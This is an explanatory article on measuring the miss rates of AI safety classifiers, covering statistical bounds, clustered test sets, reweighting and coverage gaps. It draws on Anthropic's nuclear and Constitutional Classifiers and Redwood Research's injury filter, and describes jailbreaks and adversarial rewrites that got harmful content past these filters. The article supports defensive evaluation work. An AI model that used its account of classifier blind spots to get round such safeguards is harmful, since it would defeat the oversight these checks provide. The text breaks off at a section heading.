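# Validating AI safety classifiers trained on synthetic examples of rare harms

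## What a miss rate is and why rare harms make it hard to measure

AI safety classifiers are programs that read conversations between people and an AI model, or an AI agent's actions, and classify each case as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models use them to catch misuse, such as a request for help with building a weapon, and misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. The classifier gives each case a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. The company decides whether a flag blocks the answer, for example, or only sends the exchange to a slower and more careful reviewer.

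Such a system can make two kinds of error. It can flag harmless cases, and the share of harmless cases it flags is its false positive rate. It can also let harmful cases through, and the share of harmful cases it lets through is its miss rate. The miss rate equals one minus recall and is also called the false negative rate in the machine-learning literature. A company soon hears about false positives because users complain about them, but a user who has just got weapons advice from a chatbot is unlikely to report the miss.

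Miss rates now bear on when companies release models. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

### Why models write the examples

A classifier needs labelled examples for both training and testing. There are millions of real examples of spam but very few for nuclear weapons, and the people who hold those few cannot share them.

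Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) faced this problem with the classifier they built for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA had to keep its weapons knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic examples, meaning cases that a model writes. Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate concerning and benign test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels.

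Generation is also cheap, and it lets a developer shape the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for prompts in many languages. Its developers generated about 1.26 million prompts from a written set of rules, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, takes the same approach. About 35% of the HaloGuard prompts are harmful. Another 48% are harmless but come close to breaking one of the rules, so that the classifier learns what each rule does and doesn't cover. The developers set aside 10,451 prompts from the same generated release as a test set.

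Generating synthetic examples works well for making training data, but it is a mistake to treat a classifier's miss rate on the test set as its miss rate in the real world.

### A classifier, a threshold and a population

People often speak of "the classifier's miss rate" as if it were a property like weight. It depends on more than the classifier. Write $s(x)$ for the score that the classifier gives to case $x$, $t$ for the threshold, and $P$ for some population of harmful cases. Then

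$$m(s, t, P) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\, s(x) \le t \,\right],$$

which is the probability that a harmful case picked at random from $P$ scores too low to trigger a flag.

Lowering the classifier's threshold makes it flag more harmful and harmless traffic alike, so the miss rate falls and the false positive rate rises. A classifier that flags all traffic has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

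The population's part is easier to overlook. Say that harmful requests come in two kinds, blunt and disguised, where a kind is a group of cases alike enough that catching some predicts catching the others. The classifier misses 1% of the blunt requests and 40% of the disguised ones. On a test set that is 90% blunt, its miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 4.9\%.$$

If the same classifier is deployed where half of the harmful requests are disguised, its miss rate is 20.5%. The classifier and the threshold have not changed, and both figures are correct. But only the 20.5% describes the deployment population, meaning the harmful cases that the classifier will encounter in use.

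The formula doesn't include the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful. A 10% miss rate means the classifier misses one in ten harmful cases, whether harm makes up half of the traffic or a millionth of it. So a test set could be 35% harmful, as HaloGuard's training release is, and still be used in principle to measure a miss rate. The base rate matters in practice because the rarer a harm is, the harder it is to find real cases to measure with.

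### Ten harmful exchanges in ten million

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of which are harmful. Its classifier catches 9 of those 10. The miss rate for the day is therefore 10%, but the company would struggle to measure it.

Accuracy is no help. A classifier that never flags anything would be right about 99.9999% of this traffic.

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1%, so that the classifier flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges along with the 9 harmful ones. Reviewers who read everything flagged would find one real case in every 1,100 or so exchanges. A team could do this, and they would learn that the classifier caught 9 harmful exchanges. They would not learn whether there were 9, 10 or 900 in total, because any the classifier missed are among the exchanges it did not flag.

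The other pile holds about 9.99 million unflagged exchanges, and one of them is the miss. If the reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, the chance that the miss is in the sample is 10,000 divided by 9.99 million, or about 1 in 1,000. If they did this every day, with one miss in each day's pile, they would need about 3,000 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would have to read 30 million exchanges over more than eight years, and they could still infer very little about the miss rate from a single miss.

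### What an absence of misses proves

Suppose the search problem is solved and someone has $n$ harmful cases drawn independently from the deployment population. If the classifier misses $X$ of them, what can we conclude about its true miss rate?

The standard cautious answer is the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1934. It contains every miss rate that a test at the chosen level would fail to reject. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives its upper end as the value $p_U$ that solves

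$$\Pr\left[\,K \le X\,\right] = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad K \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_U),$$

where $K$ is the number of misses among $n$ independent cases that each have a chance $p_U$ of getting through, and $\alpha = 0.05$ for a 95% interval. In words, $p_U$ is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 2.5% chance of happening. The lower end comes from the same argument run the other way.

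For the invented day, with 1 miss in 10 harmful exchanges, the interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. Even a reviewer who correctly identified all ten harmful exchanges could not use one day's data to distinguish a classifier that misses one in 400 from one that misses almost half.

When there are no misses the algebra becomes simple. Ask only for an upper bound, and put the whole 5% on that side. The largest miss rate still compatible with $n$ straight catches satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Take logarithms: $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

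$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier catches all of n independent harmful cases, the rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 cases, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. (For a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7, because only 2.5% is left for the upper side.) Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns, in discussing the rule, that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that the drug is free of it.

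The formula that most people learn first, $\hat m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat m(1-\hat m)/n}$, where $\hat m$ is the observed miss rate, fails badly here. With no misses, it gives a miss rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tried this formula on simulated evaluations where they knew the right answer. With 100 test questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one over the exact interval, which they consider wider than necessary. Thulin calculated that the exact interval is wider than the usual alternatives by roughly $1/n$, which for 300 cases is a third of a percentage point. That extra width seems a small drawback when the claim being tested is that very little harm gets through.

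The reviewers who check 10,000 unflagged exchanges will almost always find nothing harmful. If so, by the rule of three, at most 3 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful. With 9.99 million unflagged exchanges a day, that bound allows for about 3,000 misses, compared with 9 catches, so the sample is compatible with any miss rate from zero to 99.7%. The reviewers bounded the share of *unflagged traffic* that is harmful, but the miss rate is the share of *harmful traffic* that goes unflagged. When harm is this rare, the first can be tiny even if the second is very high.

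The nuclear classifier's published results support some similar arithmetic. Anthropic reported that it caught 94.8% of the harmful synthetic prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures can only hold together if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts, that makes about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones. The exact interval for the miss rate then runs from about 2.5% to 9%. And a clean record on 80 harmless prompts leaves room for a false positive rate of up to 3.7% on harmless conversations of that sort. Indeed, when Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. (A second step, which summarised flagged conversations together, cleared them.)

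Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught concerning content in deployment. Its example came from its own red teamers, staff who try to make the safeguards fail, and who did not know the classifier was running. This is good evidence that the classifier works outside its test set, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate because nobody counted the concerning content the classifier missed.

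### Five hundred versions of one attack

The previous section assumed that test cases are independent, an assumption that synthetic test sets are especially likely to violate. A model can quickly write 500 paraphrases of one harmful prompt. The classifier will probably catch nearly all of them if it recognises the idea behind the prompt, and may miss nearly all of them if it doesn't. Either way, the tester has learned about only one idea, so the rule of three with $n = 500$ gives a bound that is far too low.

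*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses the same problem in ordinary language-model tests, where many questions can be about one passage of text. It computes the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) from whole clusters of related questions. This changes nothing if answers within a cluster are unrelated, but if they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation. Most real tests fall somewhere in between. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was three times as large as the one that treats every question as independent. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of cases, those 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about a thousand independent ones.

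Survey statisticians have a shorter formula for this, due to Leslie Kish. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to AI evaluations:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1).$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of cases in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. The table below shows this calculation for an invented test of 1,000 harmful prompts, made from 20 attack ideas with 50 variants each, in which the classifier misses nothing.

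| Correlation between variants | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 13.9% |

So the same perfect score supports a bound of 0.3% or of 13.9%, depending on the correlation $\rho$. This test can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because that requires some variants to be caught and others missed, and here all were caught. Miller's clustered formula doesn't help, since with no misses it gives a standard error of zero, as the naive formula does. The tester has to get a value of $\rho$ from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version of the classifier that did miss some variants.

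Even when there are some misses, a handful of clusters is too few for this kind of correction to be reliable. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the customary minimum. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small clustered tests the corrected intervals still contained the true value too rarely, and that only intervals from a Bayesian model with the clusters built into it contained it at the right rate.

Generated test sets need particular care here because their prompts can be closely related. The HaloGuard pipeline writes matched prompts for each of its subcategories, then recasts them in various attack styles and formats. Its developers split the release into "component-disjoint" parts, which keeps connected records from landing in both training and test. This is good practice because it stops the classifier from passing the test by memorizing near-copies. But connected records can still appear together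 within the test set, so the 10,451 test prompts are not all independent cases.

### Reweighting a lopsided sample

A test set doesn't have to contain each kind of harm in its real-world proportion if those proportions are known, because there is a standard correction for the mismatch.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of harmful case $x$ in the deployment population, let $q(x)$ be its probability in the test set, and let $L(x)$ be 1 if the classifier misses $x$ and 0 if it catches it. The real miss rate is the average of $L$ under $p$. Multiply and divide by $q$:

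$$m = \sum_x p(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\,w(x)\,L(x)\,\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the importance-sampling identity. It rewrites an average over cases that nobody can sample as an average over available cases. The importance weight $w(x)$ is above 1 if the test set contains too few cases like $x$ and below 1 if it contains too many. The identity also works on live traffic, where reviewers can read a larger share of the suspicious cases and then give each one less weight to correct for this.

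In the earlier example of blunt and disguised requests, suppose the test set has 900 blunt requests and 100 disguised ones. The classifier misses 9 of the blunt requests and 40 of the disguised ones, for an overall miss rate of 4.9%. In deployment, half the requests are blunt and half are disguised, so each blunt request in the test set gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each disguised request a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weighted miss rate is $(9 \times 0.56 + 40 \times 5)/1{,}000 = 20.5\%$, which is the correct rate for the deployment population even though the test set has a different mix.

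The correction costs precision, since the estimate now rests mostly on 100 heavily weighted cases. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. Here it is 360 out of 1,000. If one case carries almost all of the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls to about 1, however long the list of test cases is. The formula looks only at the weights and takes no account of which cases the classifier missed, so it is a rule of thumb. (In this example the true loss is somewhat worse, because the heavy cases are also the ones with the least predictable outcomes.)

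The identity holds only if every harmful case that can occur in deployment has some chance of entering the sample, meaning $q(x) > 0$ wherever $p(x) > 0$. This condition is a particular problem for rare harms. Weighting can correct for a kind of harm that appears too rarely in the test set, but not for one that is missing entirely, because there is no case to weight. The calculation still runs without an error, and the missing kinds add nothing to the estimated miss rate, as if the classifier had caught every case of them.

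### The harm that no test case resembles

How much could the absent kinds matter? Let $c$ be the coverage of the test, meaning the share of the deployment population that belongs to kinds represented in the test set. Let $m$ be the miss rate on those kinds, and assume for now that it carries over from the test to real use. Let $u$ be the miss rate on all the other kinds, about which the test contains no information. The real miss rate $M$ is a weighted average of the two:

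$$M = c\,m + (1-c)\,u.$$

Since $u$ is a rate, it lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Put in those extremes and the result is

$$c\,m \;\le\; M \;\le\; c\,m + (1-c).$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $m = 0.05$, the real miss rate lies between 4.5% and 14.5%. Importance sampling would have returned 4.5%, for the reason just given.

The gap between the two ends is $1-c$, which does not depend on the number of test cases. If $c = 0.9$, a developer could generate a million more prompts of the covered kinds and measure $m$ to four decimal places, and the range would still be ten percentage points wide. Even with $m = 0$, the real miss rate could be 10%. Guaranteeing a real miss rate below 1% this way requires coverage above 99%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's population answers a survey and reports no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same result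 is much weaker evidence if only 10% answers.

The upper end may be too high, because it assumes that the classifier misses every case of an unfamiliar kind, and classifiers do generalise to some extent. A developer might reasonably guess that $u$ is more like 30%, which would make the real miss rate in the example 7.5%. The developer can test this guess by holding back whole kinds of harm from training and measuring how often the classifier misses them. But coverage can also fall after release, even if the classifier and the test stay the same. People who want to misuse a model look for whatever gets through and tell others when they find it, which moves real harm towards the kinds that the developer did not think of.

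A synthetic test measures the miss rate only on synthetic cases of the kinds its makers thought to include, so two quantities in the bound have to come from elsewhere. The first is the coverage $c$, which depends on what real people and agents do. A generator can only write the kinds of harm that someone has described to it or that it already produces by itself. The second is the miss rate on *real* cases of the covered kinds. Real requests may be vaguer than generated ones, or spread over a long conversation, which may make them harder to classify. Anthropic noted that its synthetic nuclear prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". If the miss rate on real cases of the covered kinds were 10% where the synthetic test showed 5%, the range in the example would rise to between 9% and 19%.

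The nuclear classifier's measured miss rate was 5.2%. If it misses the same share of the real misuse attempts that the test prompts covered, and the prompts covered 90% of all real attempts to misuse Claude in this way, the true miss rate is between 4.7% and 14.7%, depending on how many of the remaining attempts it misses. If the prompts covered only half, the true rate is between 2.6% and 52.6%. There is no way to tell from the prompts alone which range is more likely to be right.

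## Redwood Research's injury filter: measuring a very low failure rate

The nuclear classifier's miss rate was estimated from about 220 synthetic harmful prompts. A few years earlier, Redwood Research, a small AI safety lab, had tested a classifier on more than ten times as many harmful cases, taken from the system the classifier had to guard. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project.

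Redwood Research used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a new physical injury to a character. Without changing this model, the team trained a separate classifier to score each sentence it proposed. If the classifier rejected a sentence, the model generated new ones until the classifier accepted one. Both models were small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters in the language model and 304 million in the classifier. No program could check whether a sentence really described an injury, so human contractors provided every label.

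### Three rounds of attack

The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a three-sentence prompt and its continuation. About 10% were injurious. The team then ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which people look for cases that a classifier gets wrong and add them to its training data.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand describing injuries they hoped the classifier would score as harmless, which added 1,492 snippets to the training data. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The team discarded any paraphrase the classifier rejected, kept sampling until it had 5 to 10 accepted ones for each original, and had contractors label them. This added 12,514 snippets. In the third, contractors rewrote existing snippets using a tool that suggested word changes and showed which words most affected the score, which added 4,904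 more. Each time, the team removed an equal number of ordinary snippets, so all four classifiers (the baseline and one after each round) trained on the same amount of data.

The synthetic examples in this experiment are GPT-3's paraphrases. GPT-3 was told to preserve any injury in the original, but only 21% of the paraphrases were injurious. Most of the paraphrases that got past the classifier no longer described an injury, so the classifier was right to accept them. A team that trusted GPT-3 to keep the injuries might have labelled thousands of harmless sentences as harmful.

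### Two misses in 2,447

For the main test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets from the same story archive and the same model, this time without selecting for injury. Two contractors labelled each snippet and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious snippets, or 2.4%. The test was practical because injuries were this common. If they had been one in a million, like the harmful exchanges in the invented service described earlier, the same work would probably have found none.

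The baseline classifier missed 2 of the 2,447. The classifiers from the three later rounds missed 3, 2 and 2.

For 2 misses in 2,447, the observed miss rate is 0.08%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.01% to 0.30%. For 3 misses, the interval is 0.03% to 0.36%. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the test can't rank the four classifiers. If the true miss rates were 2 in 2,447 and 3 in 2,447, an ordinary comparison of two separate samples would need about 96,000 injurious snippets per classifier to detect the difference four times out of five. At a base rate of 2.4%, that means labelling nearly 4 million snippets for each. (Running both classifiers on the same snippets would require fewer if they shared most of their misses.) Differences of this size can matter. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that among language models that all scored above 99.9% on a set of mathematics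 problems, failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

The classifiers missed only four different snippets between them. The baseline and the paraphrase-trained classifier missed the same two, so this test shows no effect of the 12,514 paraphrases on misses. The researchers judged just one of the four to be clearly injurious. In it, a character sighs "Not like Alex" after the line "I won't die forgotten", which implies that Alex did. In another, a character remarks that Logan "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he was hurt or that he was drunk. Because of a mix-up with the labelling company, contractors could not answer "Unsure" on the test set and had to label such cases yes or no. With so few misses, changing one label can change a miss rate by a third or a half.

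The low miss rate also depended on using the strictest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories. The classifiers rejected any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%, and at that threshold they wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless snippets. A story generator can tolerate this because it can write another sentence. Contractors who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time for the final classifier, where 50% would mean no loss. A chatbot that refused a quarter of its harmless requests would be unusable, so the 0.08% miss rate is weak evidence of what a misuse classifier could achieve at a tolerable false positive rate.

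The test used real outputs of the guarded system, and its coverage should be nearly complete as long as the prompts keep coming from the same archive. But the archive sample was narrower than the team intended. In episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022), Ziegler agreed that an accidental alphabetical sort had filled the data with stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. The test may therefore have measured misses mainly on the kinds of injury that occur in those stories.

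### From missed sentences to failed outputs

A reader of the stories would want to know how likely it is that, for a random prompt, the sentence that finally gets through contains an injury. The miss rate doesn't measure this failure rate of the whole system.

The simplest estimate of the failure rate is the share of accepted test snippets that are injurious. For the final classifier, that is 2 out of about 73,700, or 2.7 in 100,000. This estimate is biased because each sentence in the test set gets only one try, while in actual filtering the model generates another sentence after each rejection. A prompt in the middle of a sword fight produces one injury after another, and each is another chance for the classifier to accept one by mistake. These difficult prompts account for so many of the tries that the four classifiers rejected 50–60% of the sentences proposed during actual filtering,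 compared with about 25% of random snippets.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Half of all prompts describe picnics, which never lead to injuries, and the classifier accepts every continuation. The other half describe sword fights, where 90% of continuations are injurious. The classifier accepts all the harmless sword-fight continuations (10% of the total) and misses 1% of the injurious ones (0.9% of the total). After filtering, $0.9/10.9 = 8.3\%$ of sword-fight outputs contain an injury. The failure rate over all prompts is half of that, 4.1%.

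If we now test 1,000 snippets of each type, the classifier accepts 1,000 picnics and 109 sword fights, 9 of them injurious. The plain fraction of accepted snippets that are injurious is $9/1{,}109 = 0.8\%$. This is five times too low because it leaves out the sword fights the classifier rejected, although in use every sword-fight prompt would still get an output.

Ziegler and colleagues restored the balance with weights. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the classifier accepts a random continuation of prompt $x$. A test snippet from that prompt survives into the accepted set with probability $a(x)$, so giving it a weight of $1/a(x)$ makes each prompt count once on average. This is the importance weight of the previous section in another setting. The acceptance probability is unknown, but the team could estimate it without any human labels, by generating 100 continuations of the prompt and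 counting how many the classifier accepted:

$$\hat a(x) = \frac{\text{accepted continuations}}{100}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{\hat a(x)}.$$

The estimated failure rate is then

$$\hat F = \frac{\sum w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum w(x)},$$

where both sums run over the accepted snippets and $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the contractors labelled continuation $y$ injurious and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, each accepted sword fight gets a weight of $1/0.109 \approx 9.2$. The injurious ones contribute about 83 to the top, the weights add up to 2,000, and the answer is 4.1%, as it should be.

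The weights in the real test ranged from 1, for prompts where the classifier accepted every continuation, to 100, for prompts where it accepted one in a hundred. The true weight is also capped at 100, because the deployed system would stop after 100 tries. The estimator is still slightly biased, because 100 continuations are sometimes too few to estimate a very low acceptance probability well.

Reweighting also let the team use one labelled set to evaluate all four classifiers. Labelling fresh filtered outputs for each would have taken four times as many labels. Ziegler told Filan that the team had already labelled the test set when it realised that the plain fraction was wrong.

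| Classifier | Misses among 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 95% bootstrap interval | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 | 25.5% |
| After hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 | 27.0% |
| After GPT-3 paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 | 27.8% |
| After tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 | 24.5% |

Without a filter, about 2,400 in 100,000 outputs would contain an injury, so filtering cut the estimated rate roughly a thousandfold. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, produced nearly all of that reduction.

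### The misses that carry the most weight

For the final classifier, the weighted estimate (2.2 in 100,000) was slightly lower than the plain fraction (2.7), even though the weights were meant to correct the plain fraction's tendency to be too low. This is probably because both misses came from easy prompts. The weights of all accepted snippets should add up to roughly the size of the test set, as they did in the invented example, so the estimate implies that the two misses had a combined weight of about 2.2, close to the minimum of 2.

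A single miss on a very hard prompt, with a weight of 100, would have raised the estimate from 2.2 to about 102 in 100,000, or one output in a thousand. These are also the misses that a test set is least likely to contain, because the classifier accepts only one in a hundred continuations of such a prompt.

The published interval doesn't account for large-weight misses absent from the sample. The team calculated it with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. Its lower end is zero because about 14% of the resamples contain neither of the two misses. Its upper end, 5.6, is roughly the estimate when the two misses, which both have small weights, appear five times in total. But no resample can contain a large-weight miss that the original sample didn't have.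 Ziegler and colleagues warned that the bootstrap therefore probably understates the error, and that a few unseen misses with large weights could make the true failure rate substantially higher.

The failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, more than 50 times the top of the published interval. The test set had no misses with a weight near 100, but by the rule of three, they could still occur in up to 3 of every 100,000 snippets, and each would count about 100 times. This is a worst case, because it requires about 0.3% of prompts to be hard enough to produce such weights and every sentence accepted on them to be injurious. The first condition is plausible, since the final classifier accepted nothing in 100 tries on 13 of 5,000 prompts (0.26%) in a separate run. The second is extreme, but the test contains too few accepted sentences from such prompts to rule it out.

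This problem is known in other fields. *Statistical uncertainty analysis for small-sample, high log-variance data* (2018) notes that bootstrap intervals for a mean can never extend beyond the smallest and largest values observed, a serious limitation when values span several orders of magnitude. The sample's spread can also fail to reveal the problem. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that a simulation that misses an important failure region can give an estimate that is far too low and still report a small error. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) makes the same point about sample variance.

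Ziegler and colleagues concluded that there was probably no unbiased alternative to plain random sampling. They suggested accepting some bias and trying multilevel splitting, a technique for simulating rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) has since adapted this technique to language models.

### Minutes per successful attack

The team also measured how long contractors took to get an injury past a classifier. With the rewriting tool, the average rose from 13 minutes against the baseline (95% interval 12 to 14) to 26 minutes against the final classifier (24 to 29). Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes (16 to 24) to 44 (31 to 67). The baseline and final intervals don't overlap in either case, so attack times showed a difference between the classifiers that testing on the 100,033 snippets could not. Random sampling found one miss per 50,000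 labelled snippets, while a contractor with the tool produced one every 13 or 26 minutes on average, depending on the classifier.

Robustness could double while the miss rate stayed the same because the two figures describe different groups of sentences. The miss rate covers sentences that the story model writes by itself, while attack time covers sentences that people have reworked until they get past the classifier. Training on the 18,910 adversarial snippets helped the classifier with the second group, but the story model almost never writes such sentences, so the improvement would hardly affect the miss rate.

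The test may also have been too small to detect a real improvement in the ordinary miss rate. If the true rate had halved, from an average of two misses per test to one, there would still be a 26% chance of seeing two or more. But the team also found no meaningful difference between the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them missed many more injuries and a difference would have been easier to detect. That makes a large undetected improvement less likely.

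Attack time cannot be converted into a miss rate, because nobody knows how many such attacks a deployed system would face. A classifier's miss rate on the attacks aimed at it is also uninformative. The tool accepted only snippets that the target classifier had let through, so that rate was 100% for every classifier. The fair comparison uses attacks aimed at other classifiers, and later classifiers missed steadily fewer of those.

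The time also depends on who is attacking. Most of the contractors' successes were indirect or borderline injuries, and Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of similar strategies. One of the researchers, using the same tool, got the filter to accept an unambiguous death after about an hour. Ziegler thought the training had probably made little progress against some other attacks, and called the results "a little bit disappointing".

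The team's first announcement sounded more confident, and the team later published a correction. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper, said the project had gone "surprisingly badly". He had asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether it helped with Constitutional Classifiers, which also relied on people trying to break a classifier, and learned that it had little influence.

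## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: synthetic training, synthetic tests and human attackers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whereas Redwood's contractors had only their pay to gain from an injury in a story. The classifiers guard Claude, Anthropic's language model, against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need good answers to a long series of questions.

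Because so few real examples were available, Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic ones. It then tested them on more synthetic examples and ordinary traffic, and against paid attackers and the public. The published figures from these tests describe very different populations, although they look comparable.

### From written rules to a training set

The pipeline in *Constitutional Classifiers* starts with a constitution, a list of plain-English rules describing forbidden and permitted content. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It permits subjects such as school chemistry, cooking and household cleaning products.

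A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be useful without training it to refuse, writes questions for every category in the constitution. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals from the answers.

The next step, augmentation, multiplies these examples by changing their form while keeping their meaning. Models translate and paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several of these changes. The classifier then trains on many more ways of asking for the same thing, but augmentation can't add a kind of harm that the constitution leaves out.

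Anthropic also used automated red teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones. Many of these attacks "succeeded" without getting an answer to the forbidden question, and training on them made the classifiers worse, so Anthropic kept only those that got a real answer. It balanced them with about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples in the versions that used them. The classifiers behind the best-known synthetic result did not use them, because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they added noise to the training data.

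Finally, Anthropic added a pool of benign conversations from contractors. When the team kept this pool but removed the synthetic harmless examples from training, detection fell by more than 40%. Without those examples, a classifier confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry, so its threshold has to be high to limit false positives, and it then misses more harmful content.

The result was two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

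### Thousands of attacks on ten questions

For the main synthetic test, Anthropic took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them using jailbreaks from the literature, from its own red teamers and from automatic rewriting. It kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only techniques absent from the training augmentation. Claude alone blocked 14% of these attempts, and Claude with the classifiers blocked 95%.

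The 95% includes attempts that Claude would have refused by itself. Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. If every attack that beat the guarded system would also have beaten Claude alone, the classifiers missed $4.4/86 = 5.1\%$ of the attacks that Claude alone would not have stopped.

The test used jailbreak techniques that were kept out of training, but its ten known questions came from harm categories in the constitution. The miss rate therefore measures how well the classifiers detect those harms when the technique is new. It gives no information about weapons questions that the constitution's writers did not think of.

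Anthropic noticed that the classifier reading Claude's answers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. The held-out attacks were less new to this classifier than to the one reading prompts, because a prompt in an unfamiliar style can still lead to an answer in a familiar one. Some of the held-out attacks also degraded Claude's answers, which may have made the answers look more suspicious.

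The test is less precise than 5,681 attempts would suggest, because they covered only ten questions, with about 568 attempts each. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval around 4.4% would run from 3.9% to 5.0%. If outcomes for the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 58. The test would then provide as much information as 98 independent attempts, and the interval would be roughly 1% to 11%. The announcement gives 10,000 instead of 5,681 as the number of prompts behind the 4.4%, but with ten questions and the same correlation, 10,000 prompts would provide only as much information as 99 independent ones.

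The 0.1 is an assumption, though some correlation is likely. People who attacked an earlier prototype with ten similar questions got past it on the hardest question in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30. Attempts that share a technique probably succeed or fail together too.

Anthropic also used its jailbreak data to choose the thresholds. It tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Choosing thresholds on the same data used to measure the miss rate makes that rate look a little too low. This effect is probably small compared with the uncertainty from having ten questions, because Anthropic tuned only two numbers on thousands of attempts.

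The classifier can also flag an answer too late. In a check on 10,000 full answers, the system blocked 96.7%. The team then cut each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, and a model judge rated 117 of these partial answers as harmful. Counting those as misses raises the miss rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

The false positive rate also depends on what users ask about. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They blocked a further 3.4% of ordinary users' conversations about chemistry, and their false positive rate on a set of very hard chemistry exam questions was 26%.

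### 4,720 hours against a prototype

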